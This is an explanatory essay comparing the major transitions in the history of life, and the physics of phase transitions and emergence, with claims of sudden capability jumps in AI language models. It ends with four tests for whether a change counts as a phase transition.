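# Major transitions in the history of life as a model for jumps in AI capability

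## What are the major transitions in the history of life?

The major transitions are a handful of changes in the history of life that altered what evolution could produce afterwards. Self-copying molecules came together inside cells. One cell began living permanently inside another. Single-celled organisms evolved into multicellular ones, some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed, and one lineage of apes acquired language. The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events into a single framework in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Biologists have argued since then about which events belong in it.

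Writers on AI have borrowed the idea because some abilities of AI systems also seem to appear suddenly. It is hard to judge whether the biological transitions and the jumps in AI are similar in other ways without knowing what happened in the biological cases.

### Natural selection and what it acts on

Natural selection needs three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of the differences. When all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, without any foresight.

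Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a mutation that gives it 10% more descendants per generation. The ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so mutants make up half the population after about 73 generations. If the bacteria divide every twenty minutes, that takes about a day.

A replicator is anything that is copied and passes its differences on to the copies, such as a gene or a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) in a test tube. A unit of selection is any entity whose population meets the three conditions. Genes, cells and whole organisms all qualify, so selection can act at several levels at once and favour opposing traits. In a tumour, selection among cells favours those that divide faster than their neighbours, because they leave more descendants, but selection among organisms favours whatever keeps such cells in check. Much of the theory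 of major transitions concerns how selection on the larger unit came to outweigh selection on its parts.

### The list of 1995 and the revision of 2015

The 1995 list had eight entries, and a few definitions help in reading it. Prokaryotes are bacteria and archaea, two groups of mostly tiny cells without a nucleus. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus and other internal compartments. They are all animals, plants and fungi, along with many single-celled organisms that biologists call protists.

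The dates are rough. Fossil traces of cells go back about 3.5 billion years, so the earliest transitions must be older, but we have no separate dates for them. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information in Ecosystem Transformations* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) puts the first eukaryote fossils at perhaps 1.6 billion years ago.

| Before | After | Rough date | Place in the 2015 list |
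|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments (protocells) | Before 3.5 billion years ago | 1. Protocells |
| Independent genes, probably of RNA | Chromosomes | Before 3.5 billion years ago | Last stage of 1 |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | Before 3.5 billion years ago | 2. Genetic code and prokaryotic cells |
| Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes | 1.6 billion years ago or earlier | 3. Eukaryotic cells |
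| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | At or near the origin of eukaryotes | Part of 3 |
| Eukaryotes without photosynthesis | Algae and plants with plastids | More than 1 billion years ago | 4. Plastids (absent in 1995) |
| Protists | Animals, plants, fungi | About 1 billion years ago for algae, 600 million for animals | 5. Multicellularity |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that do not breed | More than 100 million years ago in insects | 6. Eusocial animal societies |
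| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Probably within the last few hundred thousand years | 7. Societies with natural language |

The right-hand column comes from Szathmáry (2015), *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*. His main tool was to divide every transition into stages, which he took from the biologist Andrew Bourke. Bourke (2023), *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, describes how a group forms, something keeps it stable, and it then develops a division of labour until it counts as an individual in its own right. Bourke adds that this happens generation by generation, like any other evolution, and looks like a step only across very long stretches of time.

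If a transition can have stages, the origin of chromosomes completes the transition that began with protocells, and Szathmáry classified it that way. Loose genes in a protocell compete with one another to multiply, and when the protocell divides, one half may by chance get no copy of an essential gene. Joining genes end to end reduces both problems, because the genes are then copied and inherited together.

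Szathmáry dropped sex from the list for other reasons. Two mates cooperate, so sex somewhat resembles the other transitions, but a mating pair does not become a building block of anything larger or give birth to other mating pairs. The machinery of sex also seems to have arisen along with the eukaryotic cell. Szathmáry left open the possibility of restoring sex to the list, since nobody has a detailed account of how that cell arose.

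The list also gained an entry for plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Plastids descend from bacteria that a eukaryotic cell engulfed long after eukaryotes had established themselves, and several eukaryotic lineages seem never to have had them. Eukaryotes have acquired plastids more than once. Some engulfed other eukaryotes and kept their plastids, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago, by Szathmáry's estimate. With two entries removed and this one added, the list has seven.

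The advantage that first drove a transition could be mundane, even when the transition greatly expanded what could evolve later. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) uses the chromosome as an example. Selection may have favoured linked genes merely because linkage reduced conflict and kept useful combinations together. Organisms with chromosomes could then evolve networks of genes, which separate replicators could not.

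The major transitions were not steps in a general progression of life towards complexity. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, stresses that simpler forms live on beside the new ones, and prokaryotes remain the most abundant cells on Earth. Szathmáry mentions a null hypothesis on which average complexity rises by chance. If life starts near the minimum possible complexity and then changes at random, the average will drift upwards, because complexity has a lower limit but no upper limit.

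### A new way to inherit, or a new individual

What do the entries share? Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave two answers, and the answers do not pick out the same events.

One answer is that the major transitions are changes "in the way information is stored and transmitted" (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith 1995, *The major evolutionary transitions*). Szathmáry calls a system of heredity limited if only a few types can reproduce themselves faithfully, and unlimited if the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that will ever live. DNA has four letters, so a strand only 100 letters long has 4<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. New systems of heredity tend to start out limited and widen later.

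The genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate sequences of DNA letters into proteins, counts as a major transition because it let proteins take over chemical work that RNA had done. Before it, RNA molecules had to serve both as genes and as enzymes (molecules that speed up chemical reactions). A larger chemical alphabet would have made them better enzymes but less accurate to copy. Proteins do not have to reproduce, so this trade-off no longer limited enzymes. Human language also counts, because a grammar lets people combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of messages, which then pass from one generation to the next.

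The rival answer is that a major transition creates a new kind of individual, so that things that could once replicate alone can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for this. The members must depend on one another to reproduce, and they must have so little conflict that biologists can treat the whole as one organism with one reproductive interest.

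Many cooperative groups fail the test for a major transition, which requires that members have little conflict and depend on one another. *Dictyostelium* slime moulds live as single cells and gather into a fruiting body when conditions turn harsh. They can go many generations without doing so, and cells that contribute less than their share can prosper in mixed groups. Humans also fail both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5–14% of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. Honeybees meet both conditions, partly because workers destroy the eggs of other workers.

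West and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are not clear-cut. Every animal depends on something (lions need zebras, and zebras need grass), so dependence is meaningful only relative to a defined group. Some conflict also remains inside every organism, so they ask whether there is little enough of it to ignore.

Szathmáry adopts a more gradual description from the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, based on fitness, which is roughly the expected number of offspring. Early in a transition, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Later it becomes a separate quantity, though still proportional to that average. Once the transition is complete, it is no longer proportional. A human body, for example, can have many children even though nearly all its cells leave no descendants after it dies.

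A "major transition" is therefore any change that meets either the information criterion or the individuality criterion, while a "transition in individuality" must meet the individuality criterion.

### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

Mitochondria are the compartments in which most eukaryotic cells use oxygen to extract energy from food. They still carry a small genome, and its sequences place them among the bacteria. They descend from a free-living organism that became part of another cell.

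The eukaryotic cell began with two organisms that could each live and reproduce alone. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills et al., 2025) gives as the most likely account that the host was an archaeon and the organism that came to live inside it was a bacterium.

Biologists disagree about how the bacterium that became the mitochondrion got inside its host. Some think the host could already engulf prey. Others think engulfing takes so much energy that mitochondria must have come first to supply it. Szathmáry accepts that mitochondria gave cells far more energy per gene, which let them run many more genes. But he denies that this shows the first eukaryotes needed mitochondria, because the largest prokaryotic genomes and the smallest eukaryotic ones overlap in size, at around 10,000 genes. Comparisons of gene sequences have not settled whether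 engulfing or mitochondria came first, and he thinks the whole picture is less clear than it was in 1995.

A bacterium that lives inside a host cell and passes only to that cell's daughters can spread only by helping its host multiply. West and colleagues call this partner-fidelity feedback. It works best when the bacteria in each host are clones. If a host carries several strains, a strain that multiplies fast and contributes little can gain on the others. Bourke notes that eukaryotes evolved a remedy, inheriting mitochondria from only one parent (in humans, the mother), which keeps strains from mixing.

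After that, the bacterium's genome shrank. Natural selection is less effective at removing slightly harmful mutations in small asexual populations, so mildly useful genes decay by chance and eventually disappear. When the host evolves to supply the missing function, the bacterium can no longer live without the host. Other mitochondrial genes moved into the host's nucleus. Human mitochondria now have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands.

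The host changed as well. Koonin argues that mobile pieces of DNA called group II introns crossed from the bacterium's genome into the host's and multiplied there, interrupting its genes. The host then had to evolve machinery to cut the interruptions out of every RNA message. On this view, the nucleus began partly as a defence. By separating this cutting from translation, it keeps the cell from translating unfinished messages into protein.

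The outcome meets both of West and colleagues' conditions. Mitochondria cannot reproduce outside the cell, and nearly all eukaryotes need them, although a few parasites have since lost theirs. A typical eukaryotic cell has about 1,000 times the volume of a typical bacterium. The sequence of steps is a reconstruction, and no living organism preserves a halfway stage. Every eukaryote whose lineage was once thought to predate mitochondria turned out to have them or to have lost them. Biologists also disagree about how quickly the change happened.

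### Unions of relatives and unions of strangers

In a 1997 review of *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, David Queller distinguished two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, the units that join are relatives, such as the cells of a body or the insects of a colony. In an egalitarian transition, they are unrelated, like the archaeon and the bacterium that formed the eukaryotic cell.

Relatedness matters because of a piece of algebra known as Hamilton's rule. Suppose an insect can either help its mother raise *B* additional offspring or raise *C* offspring of its own. Let *r*<sub>h</sub> be its relatedness to the offspring it would help raise, and *r*<sub>o</sub> its relatedness to its own. Selection favours helping when

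*r*<sub>h</sub>*B* > *r*<sub>o</sub>*C*.

The two relatednesses are equal in a clone, where both are 1, and in a family whose parents mate only with each other, where a helper is related by 1/2 to both its full siblings and its own offspring. The *r*'s then cancel, and the rule reduces to *B* > *C*. Helping passes on more of the helper's genes whenever it yields more offspring in total, so there is no conflict over whether to help.

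West and colleagues report that permanent multicellularity and permanent insect colonies have evolved only under these conditions. Bodies arise where daughter cells stay attached after division. Where cells crawl together from different places, as in slime moulds, cooperation has never become more than part-time. A larger benefit can't make up for lower relatedness, because it may be enough for evolution to favour helping but doesn't remove the conflict. This is about as close to a law as the subject has, although it doesn't cover bees, ants and wasps. Their sisters are more closely related to each other than to their brothers, and their colonies need extra arrangements such as the policing of eggs.

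Unrelated partners lack the shared genes that hold relatives together, but they gain from their differences. Relatives benefit at first from the size of their group and specialise later, whereas a bacterium and an archaeon can already do different things when they meet. However, neither partner can give up reproduction. A skin cell can, because the egg or sperm carries the same genes. In a lichen, a partnership of a fungus and an alga, no fungal cell can produce an alga, so both must keep multiplying. Szathmáry concludes that such unions stay together through fair reproduction, in which the partners multiply at matching rates, and that the group's fitness never becomes separate from that of its members.

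### Does the list hang together?

In *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, McShea and Simpson (2011) start from the old intuition of a Great Chain of Being, an ascent from microbes to people, and ask what measurable quantity rises along it. They call the answer they are looking for theoretical unity. They say the 1995 list lacks this unity, and they call the framework "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual". Queller had made the point more gently, describing the 1995 book as two books bound together, one about inheritance and one about cooperation.

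Published lists of the major transitions differ. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, compares eight versions that appeared between 1974 and 2021. Only eukaryotes, multicellularity and insect-style colonies appear in all eight. Sex and language appear in three each, and the genetic code in two. Lists from outside this research tradition differ even more. *Early evolution without a tree of life* quotes one by the biochemist Nick Lane that includes sight, warm blood, consciousness and death.

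Herron's solution is to define a major transition as a change that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals, and to apply this definition strictly. Astronomers did the same when they defined a planet and demoted Pluto. Herron's definition excludes the genetic code and language, and mostly excludes sex, since mates have separate interests and often separate fates. It adds plastids and colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war, a floating creature whose organs are themselves modified individuals.

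Language fits awkwardly among the major transitions because people who speak can still have children outside any particular society, and it produced no new unit that reproduces as a whole. But some researchers argue that human societies are becoming such units. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) introduce a volume of these arguments in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, and admit that the idea is still largely speculative. The volume closes with McShea (2023), *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*.

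Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, sides with Herron. He argues that talk of changes in "the way information is transmitted" is unclear, and that we can hope to find a general theory only for events that really resemble one another. But he adds his own concern that a theory general enough to cover both the first cell and the first ant colony may be too coarse to explain either.

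Szathmáry defends the double definition as "a feature rather than a bug" because he thinks new individuals and new kinds of inheritance tend to arrive together. A body with many cell types needs a system of inheritance on top of the DNA so that liver cells produce liver cells when they divide. Insect colonies, similarly, need signals. But new kinds of inheritance do not always come with new individuals. The genetic code and language each brought a new way of storing information without turning formerly separate reproducers into one.

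Narrowing the list excludes oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which changed the atmosphere and made large, active animals possible but meets neither criterion. Robin and colleagues object that the standard definitions ignore such effects on ecosystems, yet count the first eukaryotes, which played only a minor role in a bacterial world for about a billion years. According to Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, the philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell would stop looking for a single category and speak of turning points instead.

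Herron replies that a transition's importance is something to explain and a poor criterion for including it in the list. This seems right, because a list of only the transitions with enormous consequences can't be used to forecast how often a transition will have them. Herron's list also includes transitions that led to little, such as those that produced small colonial algae, so it can be used to estimate how often a new kind of individual has large consequences. The result about relatedness likewise came from comparing similar cases. But the narrow list is much less useful for a comparison with AI, because it leaves out the genetic code and language, the entries most plainly about information, and language models learn from what people have written.

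### The AI side of the comparison

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To set their values, a training program feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece (a word or part of a word), and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

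The measure of error is called the loss. For a text of *N* pieces it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of 0. A model that gave every correct piece a one-in-four chance has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> for the largest models. Developers increase it by adding parameters, training text, or both. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, such as a thousand mathematics problems scored by the share a model gets right. Loss and benchmark scores measure different things, and one can change smoothly while the other does not.

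A capability jump is a large rise in what AI systems can do over a small change in some other variable, and a claim about a jump means little unless that variable is specified. It can be time, as when this year's best model does what last year's could not. It can be scale, as when two models differ only in size or training compute and only the larger one succeeds. It can also be training progress, as when a single network fails at a task for most of a run and then masters it within a short stretch. A jump in one of these variables need not be a jump in the others. If a company trains its next model with a hundred times the compute of its last, an ability may jump over time even if it would have risen gradually across the intermediate sizes that nobody built.

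## What makes a change a phase transition, and what makes a property emergent?

Physicists give "phase transition" a narrower meaning than "sudden change". A large system undergoes a phase transition when it changes from one regime to another at a definite value of some condition, and the change is sharper in larger systems. A property of a system with many parts is emergent if one can describe and predict it without tracking the parts. Phase transitions and emergence can each occur without the other, though writers on evolution and AI often treat them as the same thing.

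### Water and magnets

The control parameter is the condition an experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and non-zero on the other.

When you heat water at sea level, its density barely changes until 100 °C, where it falls about 1,600-fold as the liquid turns to steam. The order parameter can be the fluid's density minus that of steam. Boiling is a first-order transition, which means that the order parameter jumps and the two phases can coexist. Here they coexist at 100 °C until the stove has supplied enough heat to boil all the water, which is over five times the heat needed to warm it from freezing to boiling.

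First-order transitions often show hysteresis, meaning that the change happens at a different point in each direction. Ice melts at 0 °C, but tiny droplets of clean water can stay liquid almost down to −40 °C. Freezing has to start with a small crystal, and forming the crystal's surface takes energy. For a crystal of radius *r*, the energy released by freezing grows as *r*<sup>3</sup>, and the energy needed to form the surface grows as *r*<sup>2</sup>. The surface energy is larger when *r* is small, so small crystals tend to melt again, and the droplet freezes only when one happens to grow past a critical size.

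Magnets show the other kind of transition. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. The energy is lower when neighbouring atoms point the same way, but heat knocks them out of line. The Ising model, a standard simplification, is a grid of sites that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The order parameter is the magnetisation, the average of these values over all the sites.

With no outside magnetic field, a magnet's magnetisation is zero above a critical temperature and grows from zero as the magnet cools below it. Physicists call this a continuous transition, because the order parameter, here the magnetisation, has a kink but no jump. Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* that the same magnet also has a first-order transition. If an experimenter holds the temperature below the critical point and sweeps an outside field from "down"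 to "up", the magnetisation jumps from negative to positive. So the kind of transition depends on which control parameter the experimenter varies.

A continuous transition can still be very steep. The exact formula for the two-dimensional Ising model gives a magnetisation of 69% of its maximum at only 1% below the critical temperature. Anyone who measured the magnetisation only at widely spaced temperatures would report a jump.

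Close to the critical temperature, patches of aligned atoms form at every size, up to the size of the whole sample. A very weak field then has a large effect, and random fluctuations are large. Big patches take a long time to turn over, so the closer the magnet is to the critical temperature, the longer it takes to settle after a disturbance. This is called critical slowing down, and some researchers look for it in other systems as a warning sign of a transition.

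### Why a phase transition needs a large system

Strictly speaking, no finite system can have a phase transition. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, gives each arrangement of a system a weight of *e*<sup>−*E*/*T*</sup>, where *E* is the arrangement's energy and *T* is the temperature. The sum of these weights determines all the system's bulk properties. Each weight varies smoothly with temperature, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, so no bulk property of a finite system can have a true jump or kink, but an infinite sum can produce one. Kadanoff recounts that physicists at a 1937 meeting could not agree whether the sum of the weights could account for a sharp transition.

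*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) presents the puzzle as a list of plausible statements that cannot all be true: real systems, such as boiling water, have phase transitions; real systems are finite; and a phase transition is a mathematical singularity (a point where a function jumps, kinks or becomes infinite). The easiest to give up is the claim that real transitions are exact singularities. The transition in a pan of water is slightly rounded because the number of molecules is finite, but with about 10<sup>25</sup> of them the rounding is far too small to measure.

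The rounding shrinks as the number of sites grows, which is easy to calculate in a simple case. A single Ising site in an outside field *h*, measured in units of temperature, has two directions with weights *e*<sup>*h*</sup> and *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>, so its average is tanh *h*, a gentle S-curve. If *N* sites are at so low a temperature that they all flip together, their average is tanh(*Nh*), which approaches a step as *N* grows. At *h* = 0.001, the average is 0.001 for one site, 0.76 for a thousand, and indistinguishable from 1 for ten thousand.

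A steep S-curve alone is weak evidence of a phase transition, because many S-curves stop getting steeper as the system grows. If the Ising sites form a line instead of a grid, there is no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero. Suppose the coupling is strong enough that neighbouring sites differ only 2% of the time. Sweeping *h* from −0.05 to 0.05 then takes the magnetisation from −0.93 to 0.93, which looks like a jump on most graphs. But a chain of a billion sites gives the same curve as a chain of a million, because both break up into stretches of about 50 aligned sites and the longer chain only has more of them.

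The spread of a favourable mutation follows the same kind of S-curve. A variant with a 10% advantage takes about 46 generations to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of a population. The time is the same in a population a thousand times larger, so the curve does not sharpen with population size and the spread is not a phase transition.

### A phase transition worked out in full

Random networks are about the simplest system that meets every part of the definition. In a random network of *N* nodes, each pair is linked with a small probability *p*, chosen so that a node has *c* links on average. The control parameter is *c*. Nodes connected by a path of links form a cluster, and the order parameter *S* is the share of all nodes in the largest cluster. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1960 that the transition occurs at *c* = 1.

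The derivation in *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) starts from the chance that a given node lies outside the largest cluster, which is 1 − *S*. Any other node ties it to that cluster with probability *pS*, since the link has to exist (probability *p*) and the other node has to be a member (probability *S*). To stay outside, the node must escape this with all *N* − 1 others:

1 − *S* = (1 − *pS*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

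Since *p* = *c*/(*N* − 1), the right-hand side approaches *e*<sup>−*cS*</sup> when *N* is large, so

*S* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*cS*</sup>.

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but repeated substitution solves it. With *c* = 2, substituting *S* = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.865. Substituting each result back in gives 0.823, 0.807 and 0.801, and the values settle at 0.80. With *c* = 0.5, the same procedure gives 0.393, 0.179, 0.085 and 0.042, and the values continue down to zero.

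The threshold is at *c* = 1 because the right-hand side is close to *cS* when *S* is small and bends downwards as *S* grows. If *c* is at most 1, the right-hand side never rises above *S*, and zero is the only solution. If *c* is greater than 1, it starts out above *S* and later crosses it, which gives a second solution. *S* is 0 for every *c* up to 1, 0.18 at *c* = 1.1, 0.58 at 1.5 and 0.80 at 2. The transition is continuous, with a kink at *c* = 1.

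Following links outwards from a node also reveals the threshold. Each node reached leads on average to *c* new ones, so the expected size of the cluster is 1 + *c* + *c*<sup>2</sup> + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − *c*) when *c* is below 1. That is 2 nodes at *c* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. This average grows without limit as *c* approaches the threshold at 1, even though the largest cluster is still a negligible share of the network. The growing clusters correspond to the growing patches in a magnet.

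The transition also sharpens with size. *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* gives the number of nodes in the largest cluster as roughly (ln *N*)/(*c* − 1 − ln *c*) below the threshold, of order *N*<sup>2/3</sup> at the threshold, and *SN* above it. The approximate shares are:

| Nodes | Share at *c* = 0.5 | Share at *c* = 1 | Share at *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 4% | about 10% | about 58%, give or take a few points |
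| 1 million | under 0.01% | about 1% | 58% |
| 1 billion | under 0.0001% | about 0.1% | 58% |

In a network of a thousand nodes, the threshold is spread over a range from roughly *c* = 0.9 to *c* = 1.1. This range narrows as *N*<sup>−1/3</sup>, so with a billion nodes it runs from about 0.999 to 1.001. Some theories of life's origin rely on a similar threshold for autocatalytic sets, groups of molecules that help make one another.

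### From Lewes to Anderson

The philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced "emergent" as a scientific term in 1875. In *Resultants and Emergents*, he contrasted it with a "resultant", an effect that can be traced back to its components by adding or subtracting them, such as the motion that two forces on a planet produce together. Lewes called water an emergent because it is unlike either hydrogen or oxygen and nobody could then derive it from them. He thought that a mathematical formula might some day express the process, and water would then stop being an emergent. On his definition, whether a property is emergent depends partly on what people can calculate at the time.

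In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that some properties of large systems would be hard to derive even from known laws. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, for 30 years before they explained it.

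Anderson makes his argument with a series of increasingly heavy molecules, followed by crystals. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and the molecule inverts from one to the other as the nitrogen passes back and forth through the base about 30 billion times a second, so on average it points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its handedness. Some crystals are positively charged at one end and negatively charged at the other, and random disturbances would not swap the charges of a large crystal within the age of the universe.

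The laws of physics stay symmetrical, but a large enough object gets stuck in one of several arrangements with equal energy. Physicists call this broken symmetry. In a magnet, for example, "up" and "down" have the same energy, but below the critical temperature a large magnet is in one or the other. Anderson held that the break is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and that one has to reason from that limit to understand finite objects.

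Many later writers on emergence cite Anderson's article, although McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, points out that the word "emergence" does not appear in it. These writers also tend to leave out Anderson's caution, near the end of the article, that there might be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biological and cultural ones.

### Weak and strong emergence

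In all of Anderson's examples, the parts and their laws determine what the whole does, however hard it is to work out. Philosophers call this weak emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about the parts, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Any case of strong emergence would mean that physics needs extra fundamental laws.

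Whether a property is unexpected depends on the observer, and Chalmers accepts that weak emergence is partly psychological. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines it without reference to an observer. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws out debris in all directions for hundreds of steps. The only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps, apart from a few small patterns that travel away indefinitely. Even a being with unlimited computing speed would have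 to go through the steps, so the result is emergent for everyone on Bedau's definition.

Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that any science uses it. He seems right about the cases here, since explaining a eukaryotic cell takes no new laws of physics and a language model is a program that we can run step by step. But almost any complicated system passes Bedau's test for weak emergence, including a neural network at the start of training, so weak emergence can't single out the moments when something new appears.

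### A coarser description that still predicts

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a more demanding standard. At a minimum, a coarser, shorter description of a system must be able to replace the detailed one and still predict what the system will do. An engineer who uses fluid dynamics needs the density, pressure and flow of the water in a pipe, but not the position of every molecule. The random network also meets this standard, because the single number *c* predicts the size of the largest cluster regardless of which nodes are linked.

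They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation has a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses a condensed internal representation of its surroundings or task.
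- Novel bases: the system develops a set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- Generalisation: what an adaptive system acquired for one task works on different ones.

The list is loose. A magnet can meet only the scaling and criticality conditions, because it has no representations or tasks, and the phrase "at least some" means two people could apply the list to the same system and disagree. The requirement that a coarser description still be predictive is firmer.

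Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as crystals and fluids, many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex structure by interacting according to simple rules. In knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, the structure comes largely from a complex environment, and evolution or training adjusts the parts individually. An impressive ability in a knowledge-in system may therefore have come from the environment piece by piece. They conclude that outward behaviour can't establish emergence in such a system, and that researchers have to look inside it for the coarser variables.

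They add that if extensive training "programs" a property into a network, we would hardly call it emergent. This is hard to apply to biology, where natural selection has shaped nearly every part, and their own examples of emergence include bird flocking. So a history of selection or training can't be enough to rule emergence out. Emergence depends on whether the coarser description works, whatever produced the system.

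Transitions in individuality meet this standard well. West and colleagues require low conflict, which in effect means that one can predict how selection will act on a body without tracking each cell. A slime mould's fruiting body fails the standard because predictions that ignored the cells contributing less than their share would be wrong.

### Gradual emergence and sudden change without emergence

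Emergence can be gradual. A gas has a density that holds throughout its container, even though each molecule is in only one place. In a box of *N* molecules, the number in the left half typically differs from *N*/2 by a fraction of about 1/√*N*, which is 10% for a hundred molecules, 0.1% for a million and one part in ten billion for 10<sup>20</sup>. Describing the gas by its density becomes more accurate as molecules are added, and there is no particular number at which the description begins to work. McKenzie, who defines emergence by novelty, gives glass as one of several examples in which new behaviour appears through a smooth crossover as the temperature falls.

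A sudden change can also happen without emergence. McKenzie's example is boiling. The density jumps, but a liquid and a gas differ only in degree, because a liquid can become a gas gradually, without boiling. Water does this if you raise its pressure above about 220 times that of the atmosphere, heat it past 374 °C and then let the pressure fall.

Krakauer and colleagues give an example closer to AI, a computer program that may do nothing useful until the programmer adds a final control loop, and then work perfectly. Despite this jump in performance, the loop doesn't reorganise the program or make a new, simpler description of it possible. A test score could jump from zero in the same way.

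### Sudden along which axis?

Whether a change in physics or biology looks sudden depends on what is on the horizontal axis, as it does with jumps in AI capability. Boiling looks sudden on a plot of density against temperature but gradual on a plot of density against time, because a pan of water takes many minutes to boil dry.

How sudden an evolutionary change looks often depends on whether we measure time in years or generations. The 46 generations that a favourable mutation needs to spread take about 15 hours in bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, but more than 1,200 years in humans. Both would look instantaneous in the fossil record, where a single layer of rock can span a hundred thousand years.

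For AI, the axis is usually training compute, and its scale also matters. Suppose a test score rises in direct proportion to compute and reaches 100% at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. On an ordinary axis, this is a straight line. Researchers normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies compute by ten. The score is 0.1% at 10<sup>21</sup>, 1% at 10<sup>22</sup>, 10% at 10<sup>23</sup> and 100% at 10<sup>24</sup>, so on this axis the same scores look flat at first and then rise sharply.

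### Four tests for a phase transition

The physics suggests four tests for any claim that a change in living things or in AI was a phase transition.

1. Is there a stated order parameter? Someone has to name a quantity that is zero on one side of the change and non-zero on the other, and say how to measure it. "Complexity" and "capability" fail until someone does this. The share of nodes in the largest cluster passes.

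2. Is there a stated control parameter? It should be one condition that can vary while the others stay fixed. Elapsed time is a poor candidate, because many conditions change along with it. Krakauer and colleagues object that the "scale" of a language model is really a bundle, made up of a huge body of interdependent text, a huge number of interdependent parameters, or both.

3. Does the change sharpen with size? One has to compare systems of several sizes and find that the change happens over a narrower range of the control parameter in the larger ones. This requires a measure of size that is separate from the control parameter, as *N* is separate from *c* in the random network. Many claims about language models use size for both, plotting ability against the size of the model, and then there is nothing left to compare. Researchers can get round this by training networks of several sizes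 on varying amounts of data. Biologists can do the equivalent in models and some laboratory experiments, but the history of life ran only once.

4. Is there coexistence, or are there critical fluctuations? Near a first-order transition both phases should be able to exist under the same conditions, often with hysteresis. Near a continuous one, fluctuations should grow and recovery from disturbances should slow down. The spread of a mutation shows why this needs care: old and new variants live side by side while it lasts, but only because the replacement is unfinished. In true coexistence, neither phase has an advantage over the other at the transition point, just as ice and water in a sealed flask at 0 °C can stay together indefinitely.

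## Was the origin of life a phase transition?

Several theorists have proposed that the origin of life was a phase transition. The event left no fossils, so their evidence comes from equations or simulations in which a lifeless mixture of chemicals abruptly begins to sustain or copy itself. Other researchers think life arose through a long series of steps and that no single step was the origin.

### Molecules that make one another

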